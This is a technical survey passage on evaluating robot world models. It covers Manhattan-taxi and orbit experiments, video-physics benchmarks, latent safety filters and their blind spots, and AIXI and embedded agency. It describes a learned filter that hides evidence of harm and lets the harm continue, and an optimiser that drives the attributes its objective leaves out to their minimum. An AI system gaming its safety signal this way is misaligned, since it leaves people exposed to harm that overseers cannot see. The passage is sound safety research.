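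For continuations of up to two symbols, the true boundary between FF and F contains only PP. If the model separates the two histories by both PP and PF, although PF is actually possible after either one, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5.

### The Manhattan taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues used records of taxi rides to build routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, or random walks. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

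| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three networks have captured the city's layout. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, but it usually failed to identify when two histories had led to the same place.

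The team also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. The map contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on flyovers. Random errors do not explain this, because when the team corrupted correct routes with random errors at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

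The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The model's training routes averaged about 41 symbols, and roughly a third of trips of that length would include a detour at the 1% setting. About as many trips failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the model fail. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours.

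Varied behaviour in the training data therefore mattered a great deal. In the Othello experiments too, a network trained on randomly generated games did well on the sequence tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when its moves were replaced. A robot's training data should include clumsy and exploratory actions as well as expert demonstrations.

These tests need a known automaton, and we don't have one for a kitchen. A designer can still bring the robot to the same physical situation by two different routes and check whether the model's predictions agree.

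### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to worlds with continuous states. They train a model further on many small, artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, then see how it extrapolates. If the model organises its knowledge around that state, it should extrapolate similarly for inputs with similar states and differently for inputs with different states.

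Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions explained over 99.99% of the variation in held-out data. On new tasks, however, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The team then trained the network to predict the strength of gravity between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance r. For a comparison model that received the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

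Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They instead used continuous coordinates and noisy training histories. When the network received 100 past positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. When it received only two, a probe could recover the force almost perfectly, as one would expect if the network had learned Newton's law. The network that received 100 positions made better long-range predictions.

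So design choices affect which regularities a network learns, and we cannot tell from accurate predictions which ones it has learned. The evidence for the force network comes from probes, though, so it does not prove that the network uses the force to calculate its predictions.

### Physical laws in video generators

In 2024, many researchers hoped that video generators would discover physical laws if they became large enough. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simple two-dimensional videos in which a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curve. The team trained models of 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and a program measured the balls' velocities.

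Within the training range, more data and larger models reduced the error. For the ball at constant speed, the largest model reached an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the measuring program's own error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427. Scale did not solve this problem. As the data grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, a medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

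The models handled new combinations of familiar objects better. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object and kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but 10% when it had trained on 60. The models also did fairly well on speeds that fell in small gaps within the training range.

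The errors outside the training range looked like imitation of the nearest example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason. Another, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. For a robot, this means varying speeds, weights and combinations in training until they surround the situations it will face. However, these were small models trained from scratch, so the study does not show what current generators can do.

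### Physical accuracy in 2026

*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests interventions with 222 pairs of experiments that differ in a single condition. For example, an unpeeled orange floats, while a peeled one sinks. The model receives a starting image and the condition, but not the result. The pairs expose a weakness that single videos can hide, because a model that always shows a floating orange is right half the time but never gets a pair right.

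*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the videos directly. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, and software can check that ratio without knowing the video's scale. The benchmark has 40 such tasks. Of the 100 points for each video, 15 are for consistency and 85 for physics.

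| Model | *SciWorldBench*: single videos correct | *SciWorldBench*: both of a pair correct | *Last Exam*: points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 53.8% | 24.8% | 57.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 45.0% | 15.8% | not tested |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | 44.6% | 15.3% | not tested |
| Wan 3.0 | 43.2% | 12.6% | not tested |
| MiniMax-H3 | 39.9% | 7.2% | 54.9 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 37.8% | 9.0% | 42.5 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 28.8% | 3.6% | 35.7 |

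MiniMax-H3 is close to Seedance 2.5 on measured physics but far behind it on pairs where a condition changes, so a model can produce realistic motion without responding correctly to the change. Even for Seedance 2.5, 56% of the pairs with clear outcomes showed the same outcome under both conditions.

Some of these failures occur even when the system can work out the answer. When asked in text, Cosmos3-Super predicted both outcomes correctly for 63.1% of pairs, but it generated both correctly for only 9.0%. As with probes, information in a system may not affect its predictions. Telling six open-weight models the correct outcome raised their average pair score from 5.6% to only 19.5%, so they also have trouble depicting an outcome they are given.

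In the *Last Exam*, every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.6, which implies 14 to 17 out of 100 for the physics alone. All eight models, however, scored above 93 for water settling to the same level in connected vessels. Gao and colleagues checked their measuring software on artificial videos with correct physics, which scored 97.5 on average.

A third method compares generated videos with real recordings. Physics-IQ has 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles, and the difference between the two takes shows how much natural variation to allow. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano et al., 2026) found that over a third of the benchmark's text prompts were unclear and that almost 30% of its videos contained irrelevant movement that affected the scores. When six models were ranked again after corrections, about a quarter of the pairs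 swapped order (a rank correlation of 0.46), so small differences on any one benchmark are a poor reason to choose a model. On the corrected benchmark, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports a score of 45.5% for its own model, the highest of 17 in a comparison from September 2026.

### Does visual quality predict success in control?

All these scores are open-loop, meaning that nobody acts on the model's predictions. In a closed-loop test, an agent uses the predictions to act, observes the result and plans again. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that closed-loop testing is closer to real use, because small errors can accumulate and break control.

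The results in *World-in-World* (Zhang et al., 2025) depend heavily on the task. Each row compares the same vision-language model agent without a world model and with the best world model tested.

| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

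The last gain is only four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. Video generators that had not been fine-tuned on robot data gave no improvement on that task. Predicting a new view of a room is apparently much easier than predicting what happens when a gripper touches a cup. A weaker agent gained more from a fine-tuned video model, improving from 24.0% to 44.7% on the robot-arm task.

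Visual quality is at best a weak predictor of success in control. In *WorldArena*, Shang and colleagues found that the best-looking commercial generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, had only limited advantages on robot-specific measures. In *World-in-World*, fine-tuning on actions and their results helped more than switching to a stronger video generator. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also questions the assumption that a higher video-quality score means a better simulator. The physics benchmarks of 2026 did not measure control, so a high score on them does not show that a model will succeed at it.

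Models that never generate images can do very well on small tasks. In results that Yuan and colleagues collected in 2026, these models' average success across four simulated control tasks ranged from 81% to 98%. One system, INTACT, averaged 81% with a standard search and 97% when a trained network guided its planning.

A closed-loop score therefore measures the model and planner together. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls success in the real task the most faithful test of a world model, but notes that it reveals little about why a failure occurred. The earlier tests can help find the cause. If the model's rollouts of the failed plan match what happened, the cause is more likely to be the planner or its score.

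World models can also help choose between robot controllers. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) describes WorldEval, which runs each controller inside a learned model and ranks the results. Its rankings correlated strongly with real-world performance. A model can be useful for ranking controllers even if its success rates are wrong, as long as they are wrong by a similar amount for every controller.

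### When a patchwork is good enough

A set of shortcuts may be enough for a task. The taxi model found shortest routes without a coherent map, and the ellipse network predicted orbits better than the one that encoded force. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also found that Othello networks often reconstructed a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, which is enough for predicting legal moves.

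This defence holds if the system keeps facing situations like those in its training data, its goal stays the same, and it can recover from occasional mistakes. A robot that carries towels along one corridor and stops when something blocks the way may meet these conditions. The Othello networks no longer met them once their task changed. Those that relied less on the true board tended to do worse at new tasks such as judging which player had more pieces.

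Planning makes the conditions harder to meet. A planner compares many untried action sequences, and it may choose one because the model is wrong about it. The planner can therefore lead the robot into unfamiliar situations even when nothing in the kitchen has changed. A designer can estimate this risk by repeating the detour test in a simulator, replacing 1% of the robot's actions with other permitted ones and checking whether the failure rate stays acceptable for the task.

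## Checking that the state holds what safety depends on

A world model can predict well on average and still lack a fact that safety depends on. Suppose a robot is heating oil, and its world model represents the oil with the same state at 100°C and 250°C. The robot can prevent a fire only by taking the pan off the heat at both temperatures, which leaves the oil too cool to cook with. A controller can avoid a danger that its state doesn't represent only by also giving up the safe actions that it can't tell apart from the dangerous ones.

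*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore separates task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. A state that is enough to predict rewards may not be enough to choose a safe action, as in the wet floor example.

### Attributes that an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related omission, in a robot's objective instead of its state. In the paper's model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources make some combinations impossible. The robot's objective covers only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

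One theorem shows that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because the robot can lower any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. A second theorem shows that the person's utility eventually falls below any chosen level under two conditions. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

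Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement and shifts resources evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so someone who checked the results early would have approved of the objective. The total then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0.

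If the state omits an attribute, so does any objective that a planner computes from that state. The argument therefore also applies when the robot can sacrifice the attribute to gain something the objective counts. But the theorems assume unlimited optimisation and competition for resources, so a robot that boils one kettle may never harm the missing attribute.

A gap in the state is harder to fix than a gap in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies for an objective that omits attributes: the robot can hold those attributes constant, or a person can keep updating the objective. Neither works if the state also omits the attributes, because the robot can't deliberately hold constant what its state doesn't record, or pursue an objective that refers to it. Adding the attributes to the state makes both remedies possible, but someone still has to write an objective or a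 constraint that uses them.

### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter keeps the constraint separate from the objective, so the robot can't trade safety for reward. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one from four parts:

1. An encoder turns camera images and other sensor readings into a latent state z.
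2. A failure classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled images to output a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures.
3. A value function V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on.
4. An override rule lets the proposed action through if V is above a threshold ε in the next predicted state. Otherwise, the robot takes the action that leads to the highest V.

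The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The minimum makes V remember the worst moment on the way, whereas an ordinary value function adds up rewards and could let a good moment make up for a bad one.

Suppose a robot carries a tray of glasses, and ℓ is 0.8 when the tray is steady, 0.3 when the glasses are tipping and −1 when they have fallen. Once the glasses tip, every action leads to a fall, so V(tipping) = min{0.3, −1} = −1. A slow movement keeps the tray steady, so V(steady) = 0.8. If the task controller proposes a sudden jerk that would tip the glasses, the filter overrides it, although the classifier alone would rate the tipping state as safe.

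Nakamura and colleagues learn V by reinforcement learning on rollouts inside the world model, with a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fall at step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. On a real robot arm, the method stopped a human operator from spilling sweets out of an open bag while still allowing gentle movements.

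Even solving the value equation perfectly would only ensure that the robot avoids failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. The labels also fix what counts as failure before the robot starts work. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user add a constraint later by supplying an image of what must not happen. The world model's raw latents were often a poor guide to whether a situation resembled that image, so they trained another network to pick out features relevant to failure, though it can only use information the encoder has kept.

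### Hot wax and spilled rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the sensors miss something important in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In their wax task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on camera and infrared images, then built a safety filter on each. The task controller always left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it before the wax got too hot. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

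In the rice task, the arm tips an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. A spill counts as more than five grains visible outside the bottle. One model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Kim and colleagues switched off the override and ran 50 trials with a full bottle. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to over half of the action sequences that then caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

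The two tasks show different faults:

- With an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the system is violating the constraint now. An ordinary camera image shows little about the temperature of wax.
- With a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it has happened, but the observations are not enough to forecast it. Anyone can see spilled rice, but not whether a closed bottle contains any.

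An estimation gap can lead a filter to prevent the evidence of harm instead of the harm itself. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, a vehicle is on a hot plate, and camera images reveal burn damage only after it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where it kept overheating but the images never showed the damage. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off the plate in time.

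### Measuring how much a sensor reveals

Kim and colleagues use mutual information to look for estimation gaps before anyone deploys the robot. If Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X is an observation, their mutual information is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. Computing this exactly is hard, so they estimate a lower bound:

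1. Collect recordings that the encoder did not train on, and label each frame.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the probability of "unsafe" from the encoder's output.
3. Use separate recordings to adjust these probabilities so that they match how often failures occur.
4. On the remaining recordings, calculate the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label.
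5. Subtract the cross-entropy from H(Y) and divide by H(Y).

A score of 0 means the probe extracted no useful information from the observation, and a score of 1 means the probe removed all uncertainty about the label.

Suppose 10% of frames show overheated wax, so H(Y) is 0.47 bits. With camera images, the probe can separate the frames into two equal groups, one where no frames show overheated wax and one where 20% do. The remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, which gives a score of 0.23. But the most accurate prediction is still "safe" for every frame, so the probe's accuracy is 90%, the same as it would be without images.

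The real results have the same pattern. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on safe frames and accuracy on unsafe frames.

| Task and sensor | Normalised score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
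| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The camera looks adequate for the wax task based on its accuracy of 0.870, but its score of 0.221 is a clear sign that it may not be. Balanced accuracy shows much of the same problem and is easier to compute. As with any linear probe, a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent. The wax figures also come from only 40 recordings, and Kim and colleagues used a tenth of them, or four, for the final evaluation.

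The rice results show that the test cannot detect a prediction gap. The camera scores 0.962 because it shows spills that have already happened, while touch scores only 0.221, even though touch makes spills predictable. To detect prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues give the model three steps of history, roll it forward 16 steps and check whether it predicts the correct safety label. The problem was again hard to see in the averages. The two rice models had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.988 and 0.991, but on the rollouts where they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

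### Two remedies and their cost in caution

For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct both the camera and the infrared images, so the robot didn't need an infrared camera during operation. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The new model's mutual-information score was only 0.15, because extra training could not make temperature visible in an ordinary image. The training did improve predictions of what actions do, raising the F1 score on rollouts from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 with infrared input. The original camera-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would also end in overheating, so its filter had no basis for favoring that action. The new filter could select the right response but not time it exactly, so it usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary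 and at more variable temperatures.

For the rice task, the researchers kept the model and changed the threshold for overriding an action. They used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from past cases so that a new case of the same kind rarely falls on the wrong side of it. They took 50 recorded spills, noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted just before each one, and set the threshold at the sixth lowest of these 50 values. A new spill has at most a 6 in 51 chance, or about 12%, of getting a lower value and being missed by the filter.

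The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill rice in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. The camera-only filter therefore treated full and empty bottles almost alike and stayed safe by refusing most pours. The 12% limit also depends on new spills resembling the recorded ones, so it may not hold for a bottle of oil.

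### Hidden dangers that leave no trace

A margin for error can make up for some missing information, but not all. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a system of two quantities, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, which never affects x₁ and is unstable, like the modes that Toso and colleagues studied. In a simplified version, the system is safe as long as 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least 0. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ keeps doubling, the system is safe forever when x₂ starts at 0, but eventually becomes unsafe when x₂ starts at 0.01.

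The latent state is identical in both cases, and the world model predicts it perfectly. No monitor that reads only the latents and actions can distinguish the cases, so the designer has to change the encoder or add a sensor.

Safety is easier to ensure if the hidden quantity settles by itself, affects something visible, or can do only limited harm. Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect as the largest amount by which true safety can fall below a reference value among the states that share a latent. A filter then needs two margins, one for errors in the latent model and one for the fiber defect. Suppose wax can be 15°C hotter than a filter's estimate without changing the latent, and model error can add 3°C. To keep the wax below 72°C, the filter has to keep its estimate below 54°C. In tests with a simulated pole on a cart, the fiber defect indicated which encoders could support a useful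 guarantee, while the model error did not.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state of the world, which a designer rarely has. In their November paper on conservatism, Mootz and colleagues replace the fiber defect with the overlap, which can be calculated from labelled recordings. They group similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe cases, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the safe ones in order to refuse the unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of all safe cases that lie in these mixed cells. If 60 of 100 safe cases share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 0.6, and such a filter must refuse at least 60% of the safe cases to refuse every unsafe one.

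One experiment tested three safety filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball around a block that only the camera can detect. The first filter used the planner's own latent, the second used a latent from a world model that was also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each filter had a trained classifier with a threshold calibrated to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

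| | Planner's latent | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder cut wall hits to 6% and block hits to 1%. It allowed more wall hits than the other two filters, which had almost none because they stopped the ball so often.

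The block results matter most for an evaluator. All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the filter on the planner's latent missed 15% of the dangers that the block caused. Most dangers came from walls, so the average hid this failure. To find the reason, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent could not tell the two scenes apart in any pair, while the filter with added safety labels did so in 10% of pairs and the filter with a separate encoder in 86%. The planner's latent had lost the block even though it was in the images. Mootz and colleagues had trained that latent with Toso and colleagues' method, which protects only information about what the robot's actions can influence.

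These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit may not hold for the actions a planner selects.

### Filters that allow for errors in the model

Even if the state holds the right facts, the model may predict them wrongly in unfamiliar situations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car heading into a danger zone that the model's training data never covered. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the safety filter did not intervene.

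Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the situation as a failure. In the value equation, ℓ(z) becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The robot then avoids both known failures and situations where the predictions are unreliable. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on ordinary recordings, which limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter notices a new danger.

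In a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack, tested from 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with Nakamura and colleagues' filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

However, disagreement is an unreliable warning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error near the training behaviour, but only 0.027 under random actions. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three predictors on a simulated block-pushing task. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.79-fold, but disagreement fell to 0.77 of its normal level and flagged only 2% of the runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement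 more than any change in friction.

The predictors did not use the block's response to being pushed, so they all missed the slippery floor in the same way. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied set of predictors would not help. They also cite *Biased Dreams* (2026), which found that long rollouts drift towards familiar latent states, where the predictors agree even as the predictions get worse.

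The gap between the predicted latent and the next observed one did roughly double on the slippery floor. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) builds a filter on this signal. At each step, the filter computes the gap as eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖, where zₜ is the observed latent and ẑₜ is the prediction. It uses recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the lowest value of V in the ball. If the model has been accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes.

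The size of the ball depends on a running number αₜ, the share of past errors that the ball may leave out:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target rate of misses, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the ball and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the ball, and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. The ball also has a maximum size, which keeps the filter from considering meaningless latents.

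They prove a limit on how often errors fall outside the ball, but it is loose for short runs. With the settings of their simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% probability that errors fall outside the ball on no more than 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. The limit also applies to latent errors, not accidents.

The practical results are stronger. Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying recorded successes and failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. In a simulated task with similar disruptions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled. Searching the ball raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 available.

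*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead optimises a filter for robustness against disturbances in the latent state. This improved safety in a pouring task with fixed physics, where the uncertainty came from partial observability and model errors. Such a filter can act conservatively before anything goes wrong, while Cao and Bansal's does so only after it detects an error, and in the example of the hidden quantity x₂ no detectable error ever occurs.

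### A checklist for an evaluator

1. For each harm, write down the physical quantity that determines it and the last moment at which the robot can still prevent it.
2. Create pairs of situations that differ only in that quantity. If the sensor readings are the same, add a sensor. If only the latents are the same, retrain the encoder or add a separate one for safety.
3. Measure the normalised mutual information and the balanced accuracy for the present safety label, then test predictions of the label over the time the robot needs to react.
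4. Start the robot close to danger and let the filter take over. Record whether its action prevents the harm as well as whether it intervenes.
5. Break down missed dangers by cause, and calibrate rare causes separately if there are enough examples.
6. Report how many safe actions the filter refuses, especially in situations that look like dangerous ones.
7. Change the physics without changing the appearance, for example with a heavier pan or a more slippery floor, and check that the warning signal rises before the damage is done.
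8. Run the tests with the planner that the robot will use, and run enough of them. Twenty trials without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

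## Acting when the real world lies outside the model

A model's state can include every fact that safety depends on while the model still has the wrong rules for how those facts change. If the model class is misspecified, more data will not correct the rules. An obvious remedy is to enlarge the class, and theorists have worked out what happens when it contains every environment a computer could simulate.

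### A class with every computable environment

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964, and Soares (2015) describes it in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. It starts with every program that could be producing the observations and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, it deletes the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts the next observation from the weights of those that remain. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment.

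Suppose the shortest program that prints alternating heads and tails takes 20 bits. Solomonoff induction gives it a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A predictor's log loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what happened. Solomonoff induction's log loss never exceeds that program's by more than 20 bits, however long the sequence gets.

In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to this predictor to define an ideal agent called AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step k as

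aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

U is a universal computer and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that fit both the past and one possible future. AIXI uses these weights to average the total reward up to the final step m, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

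Even a correct model would not prevent every mistake. Soares describes a button that deducts 1 point when pressed, adds 10 points h steps later and deducts another 100 points one step after that. If AIXI plans only h steps ahead, it keeps pressing the button, although each press loses 91 points overall.

### A predictor that rules out its own world

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI, so a practical version has to limit the programs it considers. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs that are below a certain length and run for at most t steps between observations. To check them all, the inductor has to run for more than t steps. Any program that simulates a world containing the inductor must also run for more than t steps, so the inductor assigns zero probability to every world it could be in.

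Raising t, the limit on how many steps each program can run, does not help, because the inductor then needs more steps too. There are about a million programs of up to 20 bits, so at 1,000 steps each, the inductor may need a billion steps per observation. If its designer raises t to a billion to make room for a world that takes that many steps to compute, the inductor may need 10¹⁵ steps.

The argument rules out an exact simulation of the world, though an approximation is often enough. A robot can predict when a kettle will boil without simulating its own processor. But leaving out the processor matters when the world responds to the agent's computation. In a game Soares describes, a box of prizes destroys itself if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Taking one prize is easy, while taking all ten requires a long calculation that heats the agent up. In AIXI's framework, only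 the chosen action can affect the environment, so AIXI cannot represent the heat produced by choosing.

### Agents that are part of their environment

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded if it is part of the environment it acts on. Such an agent has no clear boundary through which all its inputs and outputs pass. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. A household robot is an example, since a housemate can move its camera, drain its battery or learn its habits.

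Embedded agents can also affect the things they are trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the future route of a road while the construction team reads each map and builds the road somewhere else. No map can be right in this case, however expressive the mapmaker's language is.

Bayesian learning theory usually assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Some guarantees hold without this assumption. For example, AIXI's predictions have bounded loss compared with any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume realizability. Without realizability, probabilities may oscillate forever, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

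Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, offer a partial solution. They answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and avoid paradoxes by answering some questions at random. An agent with such an oracle can include agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to design agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and proves that the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses.

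In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider a version of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as one sequence and predicts both with Solomonoff's method. AIXI is uncomputable, so its own actions may lie outside the method's model class, which contains only computable processes. In a world that repeats the agent's last action, there are action sequences for which the predictor never settles on that rule. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic worlds, and the agent might never choose those actions anyway. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective oracles for self-prediction, but note that agents using them still need unlimited computation. A real robot has limited computation, so it has to work with a model class that leaves out the true world.

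### Updating when every hypothesis is false

Suppose a sequence alternates perfectly between heads and tails, and a model allows only independent flips with a heads probability of 0.4 or 0.7. The two hypotheses start out equally likely. Each pair of flips contains one head and one tail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the second. After 100 flips, the odds are

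(0.24 / 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

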